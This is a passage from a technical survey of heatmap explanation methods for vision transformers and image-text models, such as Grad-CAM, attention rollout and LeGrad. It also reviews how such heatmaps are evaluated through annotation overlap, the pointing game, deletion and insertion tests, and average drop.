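$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_{i,k}}, \qquad L_i^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c z_{i,k}\Big)$$

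Grad-CAM fails at the output of the last block, the closest counterpart to the last convolutional layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that only the class token goes on to the classifier, so the gradients at all the patch tokens are zero. This makes the channel weights zero and the heatmap blank.

Including the class token when averaging the gradients hides the problem. The class token's gradient isn't zero, so the channel weights aren't zero either, and the heatmap shows a pattern over patches that cannot affect the score. The heatmaps for the VGG network that couldn't use the bottom of the image had the same error.

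The solution is to use an earlier layer. At the input to the last block, the patch tokens can still affect the class token through that block's attention, so their gradients are generally not zero. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, found that layer 8 of ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) gave the best results. They chose this layer by trial, so another network may need a different one.

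Chefer and colleagues instead used the attention weights from the class token to the patches in the last block, which give one 14 by 14 map per head, and weighted these 12 maps by their average gradients. They call this Grad-CAM, while Bousselham and colleagues call it AttentionCAM and reserve "Grad-CAM" for the version with tokens. A reported "Grad-CAM" result on a transformer can therefore come from either method.

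Some transformers don't have the zero-gradient problem. If a network averages its final patch tokens and applies one linear layer, every patch has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, as it does in ResNet-50. The Swin transformer restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so it ends with a spatial grid much like a convolutional network's. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, argue that this grid, rather than convolution, makes a network suitable for Grad-CAM. But the grid can be very coarse. With their 64-pixel images, Swin's last stage had 2 by 2 cells, so the heatmap consisted of four numbers.

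### Attention rollout

The attention weights in a vision transformer's last layer measure how much of each patch's token goes into the class token, but earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens. For example, a network with two layers and one head might process a class token, a dog patch and a grass patch. In the first layer, the grass token attends only to the dog token, and each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the grass token. A heatmap of the last layer's weights would highlight only the grass patch, although the grass token now contains information about the dog.

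Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised for text models, follows the information back to the input:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in each layer $l$ to get $W_l$.
2. Mix in the identity matrix $I$ to allow for the residual connection, $\tilde A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer back to the first, $R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2 \tilde A_1$.
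4. Take the class token's row of $R$, drop its entry for the class token itself and arrange the rest in a grid.

In the example, the class token's row in the second layer becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the class token, dog and grass. The grass token's row in the first layer is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives the dog and the grass 0.25 each, so rollout assigns the dog half of the weight that the last layer alone puts on the grass.

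Rollout uses no class score, so it produces the same map for every class, as Eigen-CAM does. It also ignores the values that the attention weights multiply. If a patch's value would raise the dog score by 10 at full weight, the patch contributes 1 at a weight of 0.1. A patch whose value has no effect on the score contributes nothing, even at a weight of 0.9. Attention weights are never negative, so rollout shows evidence against a class the same way as evidence for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of transformers that predict a number, therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the tokens change.

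Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and replaced one word at a time to see how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a larger model that judged whether reviews were positive, they used gradients for the comparison instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

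### Weighting attention by gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues made the maps class-specific by weighting each attention entry by its relevance and by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry. They computed relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same.

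Residual connections make this division unstable. Suppose a token's value of 1,000 and an attention output of −999 add up to 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives them 1,000 and −999, which still add up to 1 but swamp everything else. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two shares to keep them within bounds. With $R_l$ for the relevance of layer $l$'s attention matrix, their rule is

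$$\bar A_l = I + \frac{1}{h}\sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla A_l \odot R_l\big), \qquad C = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_2 \bar A_1$$

where $h$ is the number of heads and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The class token's row of $C$ becomes the heatmap.

Three months later, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) replaced the relevance $R_l$ with the attention matrix $A_l$, so the method no longer needs LRP. In the dog and grass example, if the gradient of the dog score is 3 for the grass token's attention to the dog and 2 for the class token's attention to the grass token, the dog patch gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the grass patch gets 2. If more attention to the grass token would lower the cat score, the gradient for "cat" is negative, so the ReLU removes it and neither patch gets any heat.

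Chefer and colleagues tested their original method on ViT-Base by comparing its heatmaps with outlines of objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The mean IoU was 62.0%, against 55.4% for rollout and 40.8% for Grad-CAM on the last attention layer. Most of the advantage came from combining gradients with relevance. Multiplying across layers added little, since the method still reached 59.9% with the last block alone.

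### Using the gradient alone

LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, drops the attention weights and keeps only their gradients:

1. At each layer $l$, average the tokens and apply the classifier to the average, which gives a score $s^l$ for the chosen class.
2. Compute the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to every attention weight in that layer and set the negative gradients to zero.
3. For each patch $j$, average the gradients over all heads and over all tokens $i$ that could attend to it:

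$$E^l_j = \frac{1}{h(N+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{ij}}\Big)$$

4. Average the results over the layers, arrange them in a grid and scale them.

The gradient measures how much the score would rise if the attention weight on a patch increased slightly, not how much the patch contributed. By the linear estimate, weight times gradient, a patch with an attention weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 5 contributes 0.005 to the score, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 4 contributes 2. LeGrad nevertheless rates the first patch higher. The scores at intermediate layers are also artificial, because the network normally classifies only the final class token. Using them still improves test results. On a larger transformer, ViT-L/14, it lowered the accuracy after the highlighted pixels were removed from 19.95 to 15.23.

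Bousselham and colleagues compared the methods on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They removed pixels in order of their heatmap values and averaged the network's accuracy across the removal steps. Removing the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and removing the least relevant first should preserve it.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
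|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 33.54 | 41.53 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 26.89 | 43.17 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 24.01 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.06 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance | 17.01 | 54.19 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without relevance | 17.30 | 54.68 |
| LeGrad | 15.20 | 54.72 |

Both versions of Grad-CAM did worse than the last layer's attention weights, even though those weights contain no class information. However, the test favors methods that ignore class, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. Bousselham and colleagues also tested whether the maps respond correctly when the class changes, using FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with interchangeable parts. Rollout scored 0 out of 1, Grad-CAM 0.48 and LeGrad 0.97.

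LeGrad processed 96 images per second, almost as many as Grad-CAM with 108. The simpler method of Chefer and colleagues managed 21.

Another option is to change the network. Eshghi and colleagues list designs with several class tokens or with learned prompts, whose attention can serve as a class-specific map. As with the networks rebuilt for CAM, such a map explains the modified network rather than the original. Eshghi and colleagues add that matching tokens to pixels remains difficult.

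### When a patch lights up for the wrong reason

In a convolutional network, information from distant pixels reaches a cell only gradually, and pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually count most. In a vision transformer, any patch token can take in information from any other patch from the first block on, and by layer 8 it has done so many times. A bright cell over the grass can therefore mean that the network used the grass or that it stored information about the dog there.

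Residual connections counteract this mixing, because they carry each token's original content forward at its own position. Abnar and Zuidema's experiments were on text, so the extent of mixing in image models has to be measured separately. Rollout is meant to correct for the mixing, but Grad-CAM on tokens isn't, so Grad-CAM maps from later layers need more caution.

Background tokens can also distort the heatmap. Bousselham and colleagues observed that raw attention maps often highlight a few isolated spots, many of them off the object, and they cite earlier evidence that certain tokens attract a disproportionate share of attention. Methods that multiply by attention weights, including the simpler method of Chefer and colleagues, highlight these spots too. Grad-CAM can be distorted when a background token contains large numbers. If a token's numbers are ten times as large as those of the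 other tokens and the channel weights are the same, its heat is ten times as strong, and scaling the map by its maximum then dims the rest to a tenth of the brightness it would otherwise have.

LeGrad avoids some of these spots because their gradients tend to be small. But on SigLIP, an image-text model, every method that Bousselham and colleagues tried highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. To remove these regions, they made a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked out every location where that map exceeded 0.8. The result looks cleaner but is less complete as an explanation, because the correction also removes any region the model actually uses for every prompt.

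### Captions and output words as targets

CLIP and SigLIP have no fixed list of classes. They use separate encoders to turn an image and a text into vectors, and the score is the similarity between the two. To explain a match with "a photo of a cat", one replaces the class score $S_c$ with this similarity and computes the gradients as before. The simpler method of Chefer and colleagues also works for models in which image and text tokens attend to each other. It keeps separate relevance maps for each direction of attention.

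Bousselham and colleagues tested several methods on a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 design. One of them, TextSpan, uses no gradients and measures how closely the model's intermediate features match the text. The table shows how well each method's heatmaps agree with object outlines in ImageNet photographs and with marked points in OpenImages, a set with 5,827 labels.

| Method | ImageNet, mean IoU at a cut-off of 0.5 | ImageNet, average precision over all cut-offs | OpenImages, mean IoU at a cut-off of 0.5 |
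|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 44.5 | 70.3 | 8.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without relevance | 47.5 | 78.3 | 5.9 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 81.4 | 9.4 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 82.5 | 48.4 |

The cut-off probably explains much of LeGrad's fivefold lead on OpenImages. On ImageNet, TextSpan is 18 points behind LeGrad at a cut-off of 0.5 but only 1 point behind when the measure covers all cut-offs. TextSpan ranks the pixels almost as well, but fewer of its values on the object exceed 0.5. The OpenImages test also used only labels for objects in the picture. A prompt for an absent object still has a similarity score and, after scaling, can produce a vivid heatmap.

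A multimodal language model answers questions about images in words, and it produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gu and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token as the score to explain. This suits yes-or-no questions, but a longer answer may begin with "The", and a heatmap for that word would explain little of the rest of the answer.

Gu and colleagues warn that gradients through the image encoder are unreliable in models that take both images and text, because the answer depends on how the two interact. Their results for LLaVA-CAM, a class activation method for such models, support the warning. They used it to rank about 64 image regions for questions about whether an object is present, then restored or removed the regions in that order. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average probability of the answer was 0.765 during insertion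 and 0.774 during deletion. Removing regions in one order produces the same partly blanked images as restoring them in reverse, so LLaVA-CAM's ranking did no better than its own reverse. A greedy search scored 0.931 for insertion and 0.371 for deletion. It had an advantage because it optimizes much the same quantity as the test, but that doesn't explain LLaVA-CAM's poor result.

A model that answers questions about images may also answer "yes" mainly because of how the question is worded, and no heatmap over the image can show that reason.

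Gu and colleagues also searched for small sets of regions that would correct wrong answers. Their method, TRACE, samples many masks of a fixed size, keeps the best and then samples more often from the regions in those masks. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, or 94%, compared with 70% for masks from LLaVA-CAM. This shows that the image contained enough evidence for the right answer, but not which regions led the model to the wrong one.

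### Which methods lead

LeGrad has the best pixel-removal results on the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, but the comparison is from 2024 and comes from LeGrad's own developers, Bousselham and colleagues. On four sizes of CLIP model, LeGrad did best in all eight comparisons that removed the most relevant pixels first. TextSpan did better than LeGrad in seven of the eight that removed the least relevant pixels first, although Bousselham and colleagues write that LeGrad had the advantage there.

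Two comparisons from 2026 found other methods strongest, but neither lists LeGrad among its methods, so they don't test its lead. Gu and colleagues found that, on CLIP ViT-L/14, search methods scored far higher on insertion than all others, including Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method made for CLIP. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found that, on a transformer for breast MRI, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted rollout were the strongest class-specific methods, though their order depended on the test.

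Jia and colleagues show that deletion scores depend heavily on how pixels are removed. They trained four networks to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and paired each with a suitable heatmap method. When they replaced removed pixels with zeros, the small vision transformer with rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, where lower is better. Swin and two convolutional networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed.

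The comparison applied rollout and Grad-CAM to different networks, so the networks might explain the gap. To check this, Jia and colleagues applied RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output for each masked image. RISE scored about 0.1 on all four networks, which suggests that the gap with zeros came mostly from the explanation methods. RISE also did better than both rollout and Grad-CAM in that test, although it has no access to the inside of the network.

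## Scoring heatmaps against human annotations

Scoring a heatmap against an annotation requires only the heatmap and a box or outline that someone has drawn around the object. Unlike a deletion test, it doesn't involve running the network on altered images, so the score doesn't depend on how pixels are removed. However, the choice of measure heavily affects the score.

### The measures on one small heatmap

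Take a 4 by 4 heatmap $H$ with a maximum of 1, and a mask $G$ that has a 1 in each of the four cells containing the object:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1.0 & 0.6 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, cells above 0.5 | 2 cells, both on the object: 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
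| IoU, cells above 0.2 | 5 cells, 4 on the object: 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| Pointing game | The highest cell is on the object | Hit |
| Share of heat on the object | 2.4 / 3.0 | 80% |
| Rank accuracy | 3 of the 4 highest cells are on the object | 75% |

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. The test uses a heatmap for every labelled class in a photograph and counts a hit if the heatmap's highest point falls on any object of that class. The final score is the average of the hit rates across classes. It doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction, so a network can score a hit for a class it failed to recognize.

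Wang and colleagues call the share of heat that falls on the object an energy-based pointing game. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call it relevance mass accuracy and add a second measure, rank accuracy. If the object covers K pixels, rank accuracy counts how many of the K highest-scoring pixels lie on it. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) describes the same count as a version of IoU that adapts to the object's size.

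A heatmap can score well on one measure and badly on another. If all the heat sat in the top left cell of the object, the pointing game would record a hit and the share of heat would be 100%, but the IoU would be only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict between two versions of their own method on GoogLeNet. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which usually leaves only the most distinctive part. It scored higher in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, with 85.1% against 79.3% for the plain version. But when they used the two versions to draw boxes around the dominant objects in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of the images and the plain version on 38.7%.

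The pointing game also uses only one point of the heatmap. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) cites the criticism that this is too forgiving, and instead counts all points above a threshold. In the example, four of the five points above 0.2 are hits.

### Cut-off, spread and object size

The example's IoU varies with the cut-off. It is 0.67 when cells above 0.1 are counted, 0.80 for cells above 0.2, 0.50 for cells above 0.5 and 0.25 for cells above 0.8. The share of heat needs no cut-off, but it depends on how the values are spread. Squaring every value raises the share from 80% to 89%, while adding 0.1 to every value instead lowers it to 61%, although neither change alters the order of the cells.

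This kind of haze may be why RISE, which averages random masks, does badly on one measure and well on another. In the test by Wang and colleagues, only 36.3% of its heat fell inside the object's box, against 48.1% for Grad-CAM. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) found the two almost equal in the pointing game on VGG-16, with 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

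Object size matters because a completely uniform heatmap puts as much of its heat on the object as the object takes up of the picture. An object that fills 70% of the image gives it a score of 70%. Wang and colleagues left out images with such large objects for this reason. Score-CAM's large lead over Grad-CAM in their test shrank in two later tests on randomly chosen ImageNet images:

| Test | Images | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
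|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 500, object at most half the image | 48.1% | 63.7% |
| *IS-CAM* | 2,000, random | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* | 1,000, random | 47.8% | 51.1% |

In *IS-CAM* (2020), six methods scored within 0.8 points of each other on VGG-16, and Score-CAM scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) found a lead of 3.4 points. Image selection can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out large objects should lower the scores, yet Wang and colleagues' scores are the highest. Differences in how the researchers computed or scaled the maps are a more likely explanation, since Score-CAM's weights change a great deal depending on whether its softmax takes probabilities or logits.

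### Why a fixed central blob belongs in every comparison

The object in the example covers the four central cells, so a fixed map with 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere would score perfectly on every measure in the table without using a network. If the object covered four cells in a corner instead, the same map would have an IoU of 1/7 and a quarter of its heat on the object.

Photographs are less extreme, but pointing at the centre still works surprisingly often. Fong and colleagues report these hit rates:

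| Method | VOC 2007, all | VOC 2007, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 86.6% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 82.3% | 57.3% | 52.3% |

COCO's photographs are more crowded and cover 80 kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues define an image as difficult if it contains at least one other category and the objects of the target class together cover less than a quarter of the picture. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's hit rate is 86.6% on all VOC images and 74.0% on the difficult ones, but its lead over always choosing the centre point grows from 17 to 32 percentage points. The lower rate is therefore better evidence of how well the method locates objects.

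A poor result can look respectable if it isn't compared with the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' test on an older network, layer-wise relevance propagation hit the object in 68.1% of cases, slightly less often than the centre point, which hit it in 69.5%.

The annotations also affect the baseline's score. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for VOC and outlines for COCO, and a box includes background that an outline leaves out. They also widened every annotated region by 15 pixels on every side, to be fair to CAM, whose maps had only 7 cells along the shorter side. This turns a 30-by-30-pixel box into a 60-by-60 one, with four times the area. For measures that use the whole map, the equivalent of the centre-point baseline is a central blob. In the localization benchmark of Choe and colleagues, a blob of this kind came within 11.5 points of CAM.

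### Comparing heatmaps with where people look

Researchers can also compare a heatmap with a record of human gaze instead of an outline. An eye tracker records where people look while they do the same task as the network, and their combined fixations form a second heatmap. The usual score is the correlation between the two maps across all positions, often computed on ranks rather than values because the maps have no common scale.

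For a model that answers questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with maps of where people looked to find the answer. Across 1,374 pairs of questions and pictures, the rank correlation was 0.136. Unrelated maps would have a correlation of about zero, so there is some weak agreement.

It is hard to know what to conclude about the model from a number like this. People look at things to rule them out or because they are bright or unexpected, and they see parts of a scene without looking directly at them. A gaze map is therefore an imperfect record of what the person used, and the network may solve the task differently. People also tend to look towards the middle of a picture, so this test needs a central blob as a baseline, as the pointing game does.

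A heatmap's similarity to human gaze can show whether it will look familiar to users. Similarity can't establish that the heatmap is faithful, but if there is independent evidence that it is, similarity can also show whether the network relies on roughly the same places as people. Arras and colleagues similarly consider studies in which people judge heatmaps by eye useful for learning what helps users, but no replacement for objective tests.

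### Why overlap can't show that an explanation is correct

Many researchers still cite overlap with the object as evidence that their new heatmap method is good. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* states the assumption explicitly, calling it reasonable to expect that "a dependable explanation map overlaps with a target object".

Draelos and Carin object that scoring a heatmap by its overlap with the annotated object assumes the model used the object, when the heatmap is meant to show whether it did. They make the same objection to studies that ask people how well a heatmap matches the object, since these people are in effect estimating an IoU.

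Classifiers also use parts of an image outside the annotated object. Arras and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and one that reported a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape that contained none. A correct heatmap for the sheep prediction would have to highlight the hills, and there is no object in the image for it to overlap with.

When two methods are applied to the same network, any difference in overlap must come from the heatmaps, but it doesn't show which heatmap is better. Suppose a feature map has a value of 1 in the four object cells of the example and 0 elsewhere, and a single linear layer gives a weight of 2 to the upper two of these cells and 0 to every other position. The lower half of the object then has no effect on the score. HiResCAM marks only the upper two cells and has an IoU of 0.5. Grad-CAM averages the weights, so it marks all four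 cells and has an IoU of 1.

Draelos and Carin found the same reversal on real photographs. They compared both methods with the object outlines in the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set, on their two networks without pooling, for which only HiResCAM was exact:

| Network | Mean IoU, Grad-CAM | Mean IoU, HiResCAM | Classes in which HiResCAM scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 20, with 2 ties |
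| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% | 9 of 20 |

Draelos and Carin used the best cut-off for each method, class and network, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain this result. The lead on the DenseNet variant is small enough to be chance, but if overlap measured correctness, the exact method should have scored clearly higher on both networks. The size of Grad-CAM's error also doesn't predict its overlap. On the ResNet variant, its maps were closest to the true locations for sofas, yet its lead in overlap was also largest for sofas, at 36.3% against 28.3%. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM gains overlap by spreading heat beyond the regions the network used, which fits the larger heatmaps that viewers saw in their crowd study.

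### Building images in which the assumption holds

Arras and colleagues accept much of this criticism of ordinary photographs and designed a benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, to avoid the problem. It consists of 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 simple solids at random positions on a plain grey surface, so that the background is uninformative. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask covers that sphere. Different questions about the same image have different masks, so a heatmap that highlights the centre or all the objects won't score well.

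For the 39,761 questions about a single object, the mask is a sensible reference, at least when the network answers correctly and not by luck. But the network may also have to use other objects to find the right one, and scoring against the mask counts this evidence as an error.

The correct reference mask is less certain for the other 100,000 questions, which involve counting and comparing. If the question is how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the mask could include only the cube or also the objects to be counted. Arras and colleagues find no unique answer, so they provide several masks, from strict to generous.

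Two of their choices favour the methods under test. They report each method's best-performing variant, and they leave out images for which Grad-CAM produced a blank map. A blank map has no defined share of heat on the object (0 divided by 0), but a user would still count it as a failure.

### What annotation scores are good for

If the goal is to locate an object, overlap with human annotations measures success directly, and it doesn't matter whether the classifier used the whole object. On the evidence above, someone who needs boxes or rough outlines to train a segmentation network can choose Grad-CAM over HiResCAM, and Draelos and Carin say the same.

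Annotation scores can also test a model if the heatmap method is known to be faithful for that kind of network. Draelos and Carin interpreted HiResCAM's mean IoU of about 29% as a sign that both networks partly used the background and objects that often appear with the target.

That reading is plausible, but IoU is a poor measure for it. If a network recognized dogs only by their heads, an exact heatmap would have a low IoU even though the network used no background. The share of heat on the object would be close to 100% and would fall only if heat lay elsewhere, so it is a better test of the model, although a coarse grid can still spill some heat over the object's edge.

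When neither the model nor the heatmap is known to be reliable, a low score can come from a network that used the background or from a heatmap that misplaces the evidence. With IoU, it can also come from a network that needed only part of the object. Averaging over more images doesn't distinguish between these causes, because the same one may be present in every image.

High accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the annotated region either. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain scan classifier that was right for about 95% of pituitary tumours, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the tumour in only 7% of these scans. They don't claim to know whether the classifier used something else. Finding out requires an intervention, such as covering the tumour and checking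 whether the class score falls.

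## Testing whether highlighted regions drive the prediction

The usual tests of a heatmap's faithfulness remove the highlighted regions from the image, or keep only those regions, then run the network again and compute a score from the change in its output.

### Deletion, insertion and average drop

A deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their heatmap values.
2. Remove them a few at a time, starting with the highest, and record the class probability after each step.
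3. Plot the probabilities and compute the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell early.

An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is better. Suppose a photograph of a dog has only four patches, and the heatmap ranks them face, body, grass, sky:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
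|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Insertion | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Removing the face lowers the probability only to 0.60, because the body is still there. The opposite ranking would swap the two areas.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Average drop also uses the heatmap's values. It multiplies the image by the heatmap, so a pixel with a value of 0.5 becomes half as bright, and compares the probability for this masked image, $o$, with the probability for the full image, $y$:

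$$\text{drop} = 100\cdot\frac{\max(0,\ y-o)}{y}$$

If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the drop is 30%. A rise counts as a drop of zero, and a companion measure, average increase, gives the share of images whose score rises. The formula varies between papers. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) does not divide by the first score, so the drop here would be 0.27. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) divides by the second score instead of the first, so the drop would be 43%.

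### What replaces a removed patch

The training images for a network trained on ordinary photographs probably didn't include any with black squares. If blacking out a patch lowers the predicted class's probability, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar square itself. A blacked-out region can also still provide evidence. For example, blacking out a dog exactly along its outline leaves its shape visible.

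Every replacement has side effects. Blurring avoids hard edges but keeps colours and rough shapes, so a network that recognizes ponds by their blue colour may be barely affected. Random noise hides the content but adds a texture. ROAD, a test from 2022, blends each removed region with its surroundings and adds a little noise. A generative model can paint in a plausible background, but if the removed region was a dog's face, it might paint in a new one. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that inpainting reduces the mismatch between test and training images without removing it.

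Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters for breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and set aside 116 of them for testing. Their classifier, a transformer that processes each slice of a scan and then combines the slices, was right for 57% of the test scans.

They compared seven heatmap methods. Two use attention weights alone (the last layer's weights and rollout), three combine attention with gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout), and the other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. They removed patches in four ways. Three replace the patch with a value far below any in the test scans ("black"), a value far above any in them ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's attention computation, so it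 needs no replacement value. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176. Black patches probably disrupt this network so much that their order hardly matters.

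Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four and report that Grad-CAM has the best overall deletion score under it, though the score ties with Gradient Attention Rollout's to three decimals. When only the first 30% of removals count, which is closer to what a viewer sees as the red area, Gradient Attention Rollout scores better, at 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117. Grad-CAM scores better on insertion, at 0.637 against 0.621. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the study doesn't establish which of the two is better. Both are clearly ahead of HiResCAM on deletion, but HiResCAM isn't guaranteed to be exact on such a network.

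### A map that highlights everything

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a heatmap can score almost perfectly on average drop without explaining anything. Its example, Fake-CAM, has a value of 0 in the top left pixel and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying an image by this map changes only one pixel, so the class probability stays almost the same.

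| Method | Average drop, VGG-16 | Average drop, ResNet-50 | Average increase, VGG-16 | Average increase, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 33.0% | 5.9% | 24.3% |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 46.0% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.2% | 0.4% | 45.5% | 47.5% |

Fake-CAM also comes out ahead on average increase, because changing one corner pixel raises the probability almost as often as it lowers it. On VGG-16 it also beats Grad-CAM on insertion, with 35.7 against 19.6, although nearly all its pixels are tied and their order is arbitrary. On deletion, however, its score was much worse than Grad-CAM's on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, for example 32.9 against 11.1 on VGG-16.

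These figures come from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Researchers use different formulas for average drop, so readers can't compare results across papers without knowing which formula each one used.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which adds two measures to the average drop $D$. Coherency, $C$, is the correlation between the heatmap and a second heatmap made from the masked image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Complexity, $K$, is in effect the heatmap's average brightness. ADCC is the harmonic mean

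$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{1-K}+\frac{1}{1-D}}$$

which is close to zero if any of the three parts is. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, $C$ is 0.83, $K$ is 0.22 and $D$ is 0.33, which gives 0.75. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is practically zero.

Domeniconi and colleagues got around this with a slightly different fake map, HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It ignores the image, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is only 0.5. If dimming the whole image by half didn't lower the probability, its ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, the same as Grad-CAM's. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM did about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC.

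### Grids that limit what the network can see

Another approach is to build a test in which some of the heat must be wrong, as in the experiment with the network that couldn't use the bottom of the image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this with pictures made of four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid. They chose photographs that the network had classified with a probability of at least 0.99 and measured what share of a heatmap's positive values fell on the right one. A uniform map scores 25%. There were three settings:

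- In GridPG, an existing test, the four photographs show different classes and the network processes the whole grid. The score for one class can therefore depend on any of the photographs.
- In DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier output. No other photograph can affect that output.
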